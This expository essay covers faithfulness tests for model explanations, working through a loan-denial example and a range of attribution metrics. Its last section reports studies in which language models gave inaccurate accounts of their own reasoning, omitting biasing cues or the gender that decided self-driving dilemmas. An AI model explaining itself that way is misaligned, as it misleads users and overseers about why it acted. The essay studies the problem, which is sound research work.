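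$$\text{job} = u_1, \qquad \text{income} = \text{job} + u_2, \qquad \text{savings} = \text{job} + \text{income} + u_3,$$

where job is a grade, income and savings are in arbitrary units, and the $u$ terms stand for everything else that affects each one. An applicant has a job grade of 1, an income of 2 and savings of 2, so her $u$ values must be 1, 1 and −1. The lender approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 6. What would have happened if her income had been 3?

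| How we imagine the higher income | Job | Income | Savings | Income plus savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (her actual record) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | deny |
| Change the income entry alone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | deny |
| Raise her income and let her savings follow | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | approve |
| Trace the higher income back to a better job | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | approve |

Changing one entry alone, as Wachter and colleagues do, tells us about the model, and the result doesn't depend on how jobs, incomes and savings affect one another. von Kügelgen and colleagues report that critics fault this approach for not treating the change as an intervention in the world and for producing records that break the world's causal laws. Both criticisms matter if the lender is giving advice. But if the lender only claims to describe its model, we can answer them with Janzing and colleagues' distinction between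 a person and the numbers in the computer. "With an income of 3 and everything else in your record the same, we would still have denied you" is true, even if no real applicant would have that record.

To predict what would happen if the applicant raised her income, we have to let her savings change too. Such predictions are needed for algorithmic recourse, which means finding actions that would get a person a better decision. von Kügelgen and colleagues agree with Karimi and others that recourse has to take these later effects into account. The prediction depends on the world as well as the model, so it can be wrong even if the lender describes its model perfectly. For example, the applicant might spend the extra income instead of saving it. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, likewise treat recourse as a special case that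 needs a reliable causal model to predict the results of an action. An explanation of the model need not be limited to things the person can change.

Tracing the income back to a better job is an example of backtracking. We keep the causal laws and ask what must have been different earlier, instead of imagining that something overrides the usual causes of her income. Backtracking suits diagnosis, where we ask how a different outcome would most likely have come about. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly didn't when asked about its effects.

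Backtracking usually has more than one answer. Her income could have been 3 because of a better job, other influences on her income, or both. To choose among these, von Kügelgen and colleagues assign a probability to each set of alternative background conditions, usually giving more to those closer to the actual ones. If job changes and other influences are equally likely to vary, the most likely alternative has a job grade of 1.5 and savings of 3.5. The person doing the calculation has to choose the probabilities, just as they have to choose the distance measure in an ordinary counterfactual search.

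They argue that backtracking keeps the imagined records closer to real data and needs less causal knowledge than predicting the effects of an action. But it can't reveal which variable causes which. They show that if two variables always have the same value, backtracking gives the same answers whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something else causes both.

It can't always show which inputs a model uses, either. If the third lender had approved an applicant it actually denied, she would not have missed a payment, and both agencies would have reported that. This correctly describes how her record would have differed, but it includes agency B's report, which had no effect on the decision.

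## Why do the competing criteria rank the same explanations differently?

Researchers can agree about which changed inputs to use and still disagree about which explanation is better. Suppose the original lender drafts two explanations of Ben's score of 1.0, one naming his missed payment and the other his short credit history. To test them, the lender "removes" features from his record by setting them to 0. Real applicants could have any of the resulting records, so none is impossible or unfamiliar. Two standard tests of faithfulness still rank the explanations in opposite orders.

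### Removing the named features or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed both tests for models that classify text. Let $s$ be the model's score for the class it predicted, $x$ the input and $R$ the rationale, meaning the set of features that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when we remove the named features, and sufficiency is how far it falls when we keep only those features:

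$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R).$$

A good rationale should have high comprehensiveness. For sufficiency, a low number is better, so I will call it the sufficiency loss.

| Features named for Ben | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment ($M$) | 0 | 0.2 |
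| Short credit history ($H$) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Postcode flag ($Z$) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Missed payment and debt ratio ($M, D$) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment and credit history ($M, H$) | 0.2 | 0 |

The missed payment ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces a score of 0.8 by itself. The credit history ranks higher on comprehensiveness because nothing else in Ben's record makes up for removing it. The missed payment's comprehensiveness is 0, the same as the postcode flag's, which the formula doesn't use. The two tests also rank pairs of features differently. The missed payment and debt ratio are the best pair for comprehensiveness, while the best pairs for sufficiency combine the credit history with either of Ben's other two problems.

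An explanation that names all four features would score perfectly on both tests, so the tests are useful only for comparing explanations of similar length. When a method gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many top-scoring words as people highlighted on average in the same dataset.

The tests disagree about Ben because his score is overdetermined. Suppose the lender had simply added the features up, with the formula $0.4M + 0.4D + 0.2H$. Each feature would then contribute the same amount whatever else was in the record, so for any rationale,

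$$\text{comprehensiveness} + \text{sufficiency loss} = s(x) - s(\text{all features removed}).$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the rationale, so a rationale that did better on one test would have to do better on the other. If the two tests rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, then some features must interact. The disagreement doesn't mean that either test went wrong. With the lender's real formula, for example, the right-hand side is 1.0 for Ben, but the two numbers for his missed payment add up to only 0.2.

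DeYoung and colleagues used both tests on seven datasets. They ranked the words in each text by attention weights, by gradients, by LIME and at random, then averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. The table shows two of the datasets. In the second, the model decides how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other.

| Ranking | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency loss |
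|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On five of the seven datasets, gradients did better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. The sufficiency losses in those five cases differed by at most 0.015, so this could be little more than noise. The result for sentence pairs is stranger because attention beat the random ranking on comprehensiveness but did clearly worse than it on sufficiency.

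Both tests gave the same best method on every dataset, though, with LIME first on six and gradients first on the seventh. So the choice of test may matter less when one method is far ahead. But LIME finds important words by deleting words and measuring how the output changes, and both tests also delete words, so LIME had an advantage.

### Lists of numbers that predict a fall in the score

Explanations that give numbers make more detailed claims, so we can test them in more detail. We can compare two feature attributions for Ben's missed payment, debt ratio and credit history. The first is his Shapley values, which are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, as before. The second, which I will call the one-at-a-time list, gives the fall in his score when we remove each feature by itself, which is 0, 0 and 0.2.

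Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions. If we remove several features from Ben's record, the fall in his score should equal the sum of their numbers. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I \cdot \phi - \left[s(x) - s(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right].$$

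Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $I$ is the change subtracted from the input. The dot product $I \cdot \phi$ is the drop in the model's output that the attribution predicts, and the part in square brackets is the actual drop. The average is over whichever changes the tester considers meaningful.

| Features removed | Real fall in Ben's score | Fall predicted by Shapley values | Fall predicted by one-at-a-time list |
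|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Debt ratio | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Credit history | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment and debt ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Missed payment and credit history | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Debt ratio and credit history | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If we remove one feature at a time, the infidelity is about 0.107 for the Shapley values and 0 for the one-at-a-time list. If we remove all three together, it is 0 for the Shapley values and 0.64 for the one-at-a-time list. No other list could get every row right, because it would have to give the missed payment and the debt ratio 0 each, but their numbers would also have to add up to 0.8.

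Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, measure something similar with a correlation. They choose a number of features to remove, replace many different sets of that size with reference values, and check whether the sets with larger totals cause larger falls:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x \text{ without } S)\right).$$

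For Ben, which explanation scores higher depends on how many features we remove at a time. When we remove one, the correlation is −1 for the Shapley values and 1 for the one-at-a-time list. When we remove two, the two correlations swap. Including the postcode flag narrows the gap but doesn't change which explanation scores higher. The correlations for the Shapley values and the one-at-a-time list are then −0.17 and 1 for single features, and 0.71 and −0.12 for pairs.

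A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the numbers. If a misprint changed the credit history's value in the one-at-a-time list from 0.2 to 20, the correlation for single features would still be 1, but the infidelity would jump from 0 to about 131. The misprint would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how large the effect was, but not someone who only wanted to know which feature had the largest effect.

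### Disturbing the top or the bottom of a ranking

Other tests use only the order of the features. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, provide software for comparing attribution methods, and two of its measures are widely used. PGI, the prediction gap on important features, is the average change in the score when we disturb the $k$ highest-ranked features. PGU, the prediction gap on unimportant features, is the average change when we disturb all the others:

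$$\text{PGI}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|s(x) - s(x'_{\text{top } k})|\,\right], \qquad \text{PGU}_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|s(x) - s(x'_{\text{others}})|\,\right].$$

A good ranking should have a high PGI and a low PGU. The usual disturbance for numerical features is random noise, but for Ben we can keep setting features to 0. The Shapley values and the one-at-a-time list both tie his missed payment with his debt ratio, so we put the missed payment first in both.

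| Attribution | PGI, top 1 | PGU, top 1 | PGI, top 2 | PGU, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One-at-a-time list | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

For the top feature alone, the one-at-a-time list does better on PGI and the Shapley values do better on PGU. For the top two features, it's the other way round. Researchers usually combine the results for several values of $k$. If we average the results for $k=1$ and $k=2$, the Shapley values do better on both measures, with 0.4 against 0.2 for PGI and 0.2 against 0.4 for PGU. Someone who saw only the averages would think that the two measures ranked the explanations the same way.

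PGI also differs from comprehensiveness in how it treats evidence against a prediction. In the flu example from the LIME paper, the patient's lack of fatigue counted against the diagnosis, so removing that fact should raise the model's score for flu. PGI measures the size of the change in either direction, so a list that puts the lack of fatigue near the top would do well. Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls, so it would be negative. PGI therefore suits a claim about what influenced the score, while comprehensiveness suits a claim about what supported the diagnosis.

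### The reference value can reverse the result

All of Ben's results so far depend on replacing removed features with 0. Bhatt and colleagues mention several other reference values, such as the average of the training data, values that give the model an output near zero, or values generated by a second model.

Suppose most applicants have a high debt ratio but none of the other problems the lender checks for, and we replace each removed feature with its most common value. Removing Ben's debt ratio then has no effect, because the replacement is also high. If we keep only his credit history, his score is still 1.0, so the sufficiency loss for credit history falls from 0.8 to 0. The loss for his missed payment stays at 0.2.

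Both tests now rank his credit history above his missed payment, although his credit history did not affect the denial. The high debt ratio we filled in produces most of the score whichever feature we keep. Even the postcode flag has a sufficiency loss of only 0.2. So two tests may agree only because they use the same unsuitable reference value.

### Tests that favour their own methods

Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known attribution methods have the lowest possible infidelity, each for a different choice of changes to the input. If we make tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution approaches the gradient. If we remove whole features one at a time, it's the list of their separate effects, as it was for Ben. A particular way of sampling sets of features makes Shapley values the best. (In these last two cases, we first multiply each number by the value of its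 feature, which makes no difference for Ben because all his values are 1.)

Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, since it unifies existing methods and helps them design new ones. For images, for example, they remove square patches instead of scattered pixels, because the surrounding pixels reveal most of what a single missing pixel contained. But choosing the changes also determines which method scores best, so a researcher who removes one feature at a time learns nothing about the model from finding that the one-at-a-time method is best.

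Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to PGI and PGU in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. They think these metrics may have a built-in bias towards particular methods. Their example shows why the choice of method matters. A neural network predicted that a patient had diabetes, and the patient's BMI counted against that prediction according to SHAP but in favour of it according to integrated gradients. A test based on the same assumptions as SHAP cannot independently decide between the two.

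A proposed test called AXE leaves the input unchanged and measures how well the highest-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real data. We can apply this idea to Ben if we assume that the lender's 16 possible applicants are equally common. The lender denies 75% of all applicants and everyone with a missed payment, so knowing about Ben's missed payment helps us predict his denial. The lender also denies 75% of applicants with a short credit history, so knowing about his credit history doesn't help. This result is sensible for the denial, and better than the one from comprehensiveness.

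But the idea fails for the lender with two credit agencies. Agency B's report predicts the model's output perfectly, so naming it would score as well as naming agency A's report, although the model uses only agency A's. Like conditional Shapley values, AXE therefore can't show which features the model uses. Rawal and colleagues accept equal scores in such cases because they think a test of explanations for real inputs shouldn't depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic ones.

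### Three choices inside each test

Shanklin and colleagues show that all of these tests except AXE, which they don't discuss, have the same structure. Someone who designs a test has to make three choices:

1. The comparisons are the changed inputs on which we run the model.
2. The assessment is a rule for what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison.
3. The aggregation is a way to combine the assessments into one number.

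They write the result as

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \underset{\omega \sim \nu}{\mathcal{A}}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $\omega$ is a comparison that we draw from the distribution $\nu$, $\ell$ is the assessment and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation.

| Test | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | input without the named features | a large fall in the score | none (one comparison) |
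| Sufficiency | input with only the named features | little or no fall in the score | none (one comparison) |
| PGI | inputs with the top-ranked features disturbed | a large change in either direction | average |
| PGU | inputs with the other features disturbed | a small change | average |
| Infidelity | inputs with whatever changes the tester chose | a small squared error in the predicted fall | average |
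| Faithfulness correlation | inputs without random sets of a fixed size | larger falls where the attribution predicts them | correlation |

Ben's case shows that, for the same model and inputs, how we aggregate the errors can determine which explanation ranks higher. Across the six ways to remove one or two of his three problems, the Shapley values are wrong by 0.4 in four cases and exactly right in two. The one-at-a-time list is exactly right in five cases and wrong by 0.8 in the sixth. The average squared error is 0.107 for both, so they tie on infidelity. The Shapley values rank higher if we judge each list by its worst error, and the one-at-a-time list does if we use the median error.

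Shanklin and colleagues construct an example to show that the tests can conflict. It consists of a model with four yes/no features and three attributions for one input, to which the model gives a score of 20. They calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency using the two highest-ranked features in each attribution.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
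|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different list scores best on each of the three tests. The first list does best on infidelity because the test here removes one feature at a time, and the list consists of exactly those single effects. But if we keep only its top two features, the model loses 19 of its 20 points, because those two do little without the others. Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so even ordinary interactions between features, without any erratic behavior, are enough to make the three tests disagree.

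### One unfinished requirement or several meanings?

Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why tests of the same property might disagree. People might have rival ideas of what the property is, as they do about fairness. They might agree on the general idea but fill in the details differently. Or they might agree on exactly what to measure but use tests that have different errors, like two inaccurate thermometers.

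They argue that faithfulness belongs mainly in the middle group. All the tests they analyse treat an explanation as accurate if its claim matches the model's scores on the original and changed inputs, so different standards of accuracy can't explain the conflict. Measurement error can't explain it either, because the tests still disagree when we calculate every number exactly. For example, comprehensiveness and sufficiency gave opposite results for Ben even though we applied the formula correctly.

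Shanklin and colleagues also build on Jacovi and Goldberg's point that we can't tell whether a highlight is accurate until we know which claim it is meant to express. The same is true of a list of numbers, and a general requirement to be accurate doesn't settle which claim to test. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that we have to make specific for each use.

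I think this conclusion is right for tests that compare inputs and outputs, but the framework Shanklin and colleagues use makes it easier to reach. The framework covers only tests that assess an explanation using the model's scores on the inputs being compared, so it excludes any test that examines the model's internal steps. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of test they studied, and they say a real conflict over meaning would arise if some people required an explanation to match the internal computation and others did not. Researchers do disagree about this, as the payment-first and debt-first programs showed. So faithfulness has at least two meanings, and each still leaves choices open.

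There is also measurement error. Bhatt and colleagues check only a random sample of the possible sets of features, and acknowledge that this may give an inaccurate estimate of the correlation. More samples would fix that, but we still wouldn't know how many features to remove at a time. Shanklin and colleagues are unsure whether the choice of reference value is part of the claim or part of the measurement. For Ben it seems to be part of the claim, because comparing him with someone who has none of these problems answers a different question from comparing him with a typical applicant.

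If the tests check different claims, we should first decide what the explanation has to get right, rather than look for the best test. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares a loan applicant with a scientist studying how proteins interact. The applicant needs a list of features with no false positives, because she will waste her effort if she changes something and the output stays the same. The scientist can use her own knowledge to rule out false positives, but she might miss a discovery if the list leaves out a feature.

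Subhash and colleagues also found that researchers often use the same word for different quantities and several words for the same one. A claim that a method has "high fidelity" is therefore of little use unless we know which formula was used to measure fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the choices behind a test and the reasons for them. This would also make it harder to run several tests and mention only the one that gave the desired result.

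### Axioms

Another way to judge an attribution method is by whether it satisfies certain axioms, which are general conditions on the numbers it produces. The most common axiom, completeness, requires the numbers to add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the reference input.

Ben's Shapley values satisfy completeness, because they add up to 1.0 and his score would be 0 with all his features removed. The one-at-a-time list adds up to only 0.2, so it fails. But completeness is a weak requirement by itself, because a list that gave the full 1.0 to Ben's credit history and nothing to his other problems would also satisfy it. Shapley values meet further conditions that exclude such a list. For example, two features that play identical roles must get equal numbers, and a feature that never changes the output must get 0.

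Even under these conditions, we may not be able to use the numbers to predict how a model will respond to a change. Suppose three lenders use different formulas, but all give Ben a score of 1.0 and deny anyone who scores 0.5 or more.

| Formula | Shapley values for $M$, $D$, $H$ | Ben's score without the missed payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8 \cdot \max(M, D) + 0.2H$ | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1.0 | deny |
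| $0.4M + 0.4D + 0.2H$ | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.6 | deny |
| $0.8MD + 0.2H$ | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2 | approve |

The first formula adds 0.8 if Ben has either problem, the second adds 0.4 for each, and the third adds 0.8 only if he has both. His Shapley values are the same under all three formulas, because they divide the 0.8 equally between the two problems. But clearing the missed payment would lower his score by 0 under the first formula, 0.4 under the second and 0.8 under the third.

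Suppose Ben knows that his lender uses either the first or the third formula and thinks they are equally likely. He wants to know whether clearing the missed payment would get him approved. Even with his Shapley values, he can do no better than guess, although the values satisfy all the axioms and contain no errors.

Shapley values are still useful. If Ben knew that the lender just added its features up, he could read the effect of each one from the list. He could also trust the list if he only wanted to know how his total score compared with the reference. But if the model might contain interactions and he asked about a change that the axioms don't cover, he would have to run the model on the changed record or ask the lender to do it.

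### Checking the tests themselves

One way to find out which tests work is to check whether their results are consistent with one another. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, to tests of heat-maps and found that the tests did not measure the same notion of fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some of the tests "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

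These are good reasons not to treat the tests as interchangeable, but a conflict between two tests doesn't show that either is unreliable. Tests that check different claims should sometimes disagree. Erratic results from one test would be stronger evidence of a fault, if its comparisons, assessment and aggregation were fixed. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing a test's settings to suit the task. Their work is on graph neural networks, which process data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule. They doubt that faithfulness is a sensible design goal for some of these networks.

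We could instead check whether a test can distinguish a faithful explanation from a random one. Shanklin and colleagues cite a comparison by Chan and colleagues that counts how often tests rate the faithful explanation better. Passing this check seems like the least we should expect of a test, but the check requires already knowing which explanation is faithful. For Ben, comprehensiveness rates the missed payment and the irrelevant postcode flag the same. That tie is a failure if naming a feature means that it was enough for a high score, but it is correct if naming a feature means that removing it would have lowered his score, because neither removal would have lowered it.

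Researchers can also use models for which they think they know the right explanation. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* to compare their own test with tests that delete features. In their example of how deletion can fail, two sentences differ only in the last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. A classifier labels the first sentence positive and the second negative, and an explanation correctly names the last word in each case. Deleting that word leaves the same text both times, which the classifier must label either positive or negative. One of the two predictions therefore won't change, and the test will count a correct explanation as a failure.

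Their test replaces the named features with other values, instead of deleting them, and looks for a replacement that flips the prediction. The score is the share of inputs for which it finds such a replacement, divided by the average size of the change. For Ben, naming only the missed payment would score 0, because no change to it alone gets him approved. Naming the debt ratio as well would score above 0, because changing both can get him approved.

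Ge and colleagues checked this test using logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. They treated the weights as the correct explanation because the weights show how the model works. They report that their test had the highest correlations with this explanation on several datasets.

But the tests have the least reason to conflict on a model that adds up its features. When removing a feature means replacing it with a fixed value, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't rank two explanations of a logistic regression's output in opposite orders. Converting the total into a probability doesn't change this, because a higher total always means a higher probability. Success on such a model is therefore weak evidence about cases like Ben's.

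The artificial data in OpenXAI have a similar limitation. They are divided into clusters, each with its own important features and weights, and within each cluster the right answer depends on a weighted sum of features, so there is no overdetermination. Agarwal and colleagues kept the clusters well separated and made the features independent to avoid an error in earlier benchmarks, which relied on the assumption that a model must use whichever features determined the right answers in the data. As with the two credit agencies, an accurate model might instead use other features correlated with those, and a correct explanation would then look wrong. They prove that any accurate model trained on the OpenXAI data will follow the known explanation.

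Comparing an attribution with a known explanation can also be too crude a test. For linear models, researchers commonly check whether an attribution ranks the features in the same order as the model's coefficients. Rawal and colleagues point out that an attribution would get the same result for three models with coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, and 0.02 and 0.01. In the first model one feature matters 99 times as much as the other, and in the second they matter almost equally. This check also compares the attributions for every input with the same coefficients, although a local explanation is supposed to describe a particular input.

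The lender's formula would be a harder test, because it is fully known and still contains an interaction. But we would have to decide what the explanation claims before we could judge its accuracy.

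## Are language models' explanations of their own answers accurate?

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model turns Ben down. Asked why, it writes that his missed payment raises doubts about his reliability and that his high debt ratio leaves little room for more borrowing. Ben would probably find this convincing, but a language model can write sensible reasons for denying a loan whether or not those reasons affected its answer.

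### Why written reasons are harder to test than numbers

A feature attribution gives a number for each feature, so we can remove some features and compare the actual fall in the score with the fall calculated from those numbers. The paragraph about Ben has no numbers. It lists two problems, but we can't tell from it whether either one alone was enough for a denial, or what to expect for an applicant who has only one of them. We have to turn the paragraph into a definite prediction before we can check it. The tests below differ mainly in how they do this.

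The wording of a test prompt can also affect the model's answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests which change the input and compare the outputs don't suit self-explanations. It notes that merely asking for an explanation, or adding "Please answer this question" to the prompt, can make a model's answers less accurate. An answer might therefore change because of the prompt's wording rather than the change being tested.

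This is a good reason to keep the rest of the prompt identical, but such tests can still be useful. The question is whether the lender's model, given the lender's prompt, would have approved Ben without the missed payment, and the lender can test this by running the model with that prompt.

### Looking for what an explanation left out

One way to test an explanation is to add something to the prompt that could sway the model, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using cues that biased the model towards a particular answer. In the lender's case, an employee might add, "I'd be inclined to turn this one down." If the model then switches from approval to denial and explains the denial only by the applicant's credit history, the explanation has left out something that changed the model's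 answer.

Passing this test may not show that a model's explanations are accurate, though failing it is informative. A model that ignores the employee's comment has nothing to report, so it passes even if its explanations are inaccurate in other cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem" in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). Newer models increasingly resist such cues, so the test catches fewer failures even if the explanations are no more accurate than before.

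*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests explanations by inserting words into the model's input. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, describe two versions of this test. One trains a separate neural network to make the edits, and the simpler one puts a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb.

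A model can easily pass this test by writing too much. An explanation that repeated the whole input would mention every inserted word without showing which ones mattered. The test also misses any effect that doesn't change the answer. It would count a word that lowered the probability of a denial from 51% to 49% but miss one that lowered it from 99% to 60%.

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *The Probabilities Also Matter* by correlating whether an explanation mentions an inserted word with how much that word changes the model's probabilities. Suppose we insert four words, one at a time, into Ben's application, and they change the probability of a denial by 0.30, 0.02, 0.04 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first word, the correlation is 0.99. If they mention only the second, it is −0.33. If they mention all four, the correlation is undefined, so an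 explanation can't do well just by being long.

Inserting words into a text is still an odd way to find out what a model relies on. Mayne and colleagues object that random words are often unimportant and can make the text incoherent. An explanation could be right about the effect of every inserted word and still be wrong about the effect of Ben's debt ratio.

### Comparing the concepts a model cites with those that matter

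In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test larger units, namely the concepts in a question, such as a patient's age or the size of a tumour. They use a language model to list these concepts and the other values each could take. They then change one concept at a time and compare the concepts that change the tested model's answer with those it cites in its explanations. According to Mayne and colleagues, Matton and colleagues found models less faithful on ethical questions.

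Changing one concept at a time can create contradictory inputs when concepts depend on one another. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to medical records, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. From a company's staff records, it produced a record of an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month. A language model might respond to the contradiction rather than to the new age or job title.

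Testing one change at a time also gives the wrong result when an answer is overdetermined, as Ben's denial was. Removing either of his problems alone would not change the denial, so an explanation that correctly cited both would look unfaithful.

### Predicting the model's other answers

We can test an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model, rather than by checking it for particular words or concepts. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proposed this test for language models. They call the property it tests counterfactual simulatability, and measure how accurately an observer who has read the explanation predicts the model's answers to related questions.

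How well an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers to related questions depends on which questions are chosen. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The related question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the observer has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, which isn't in the explanation.

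High accuracy also doesn't show that the explanation helped, because an observer may be able to guess most answers without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the improvement. Their normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}.$$

The numerator is the simulatability gain and the denominator is the largest possible gain, so NSG is the net share of the observer's mistakes that the explanation removes. If the explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means the observer gets every prediction right with the explanation, 0 means the explanation doesn't change accuracy, and a negative value means it lowers accuracy.

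The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. Of these, 6,000 came from six standard datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, bank marketing and whether employees would leave their jobs. Each of these pairs matched two records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, so the researchers didn't have to invent a changed record. The other 1,000 pairs were computer-generated dilemmas about self-driving cars.

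For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. The model being tested answered one question and explained its answer.
2. A second language model, the predictor, saw that question and answer, but not the explanation, and guessed how the first model would answer the other question.
3. The predictor guessed again after seeing the explanation.
4. The researchers compared both guesses with the first model's real answer.

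Five predictors did this, and the researchers averaged their results. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table shows six of the models, and its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
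| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models weren't reliably better. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smaller models, had the largest gain, 36.5%. Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 more time to reason made little or no difference.

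This test works better for Ben's case than changing one concept at a time. Suppose the model's explanation is that his missed payment and his debt ratio were each enough for a denial. A predictor would correctly expect another denial if only one problem were removed and an approval if both were. If the explanation cited only the missed payment, the predictor would wrongly expect an approval when only that problem was removed.

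But some of the gain may have little to do with the model's particular reasons. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time, depending on the predictor. With an explanation, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, and it does help anyone trying to predict the model. But an explanation could have this effect just by making the original answer seem well supported.

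### Explanations that misled every predictor

One of the dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A self-driving car with no brakes could continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice and cited a principle against actively causing harm.

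The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men. Both models chose to swerve, contradicting the principles they had just given. Each model spared the women in both versions, but neither explanation mentioned gender.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000. Its explanation was mainly that she was an executive, and it didn't mention race or marital status. But it predicted the opposite for a divorced black woman with the same job, age, education and hours. Since race and marital status changed together, we can't tell whether one of them changed the answer or both were needed.

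In the income data, predictors were more likely to be misled when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made no difference. These wider results don't support the idea, which the examples above might suggest, that models mostly conceal the influence of race and sex. Mayne and colleagues think most of the failures happen because the influence of complicated, relevant features is hard to describe.

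Chance could also explain some of the failures, because each model answered each question only once and might have answered differently on another run. The researchers tested this by running two of the models repeatedly. A predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have had an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The explanations' NSG was about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only a minority of the shortfall from 100%.

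### Would another model's explanation work as well?

A good guess at the reasons for an answer might help a predictor even if a different model made the guess. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three largest or strongest models in each family and predictors from outside the families involved.

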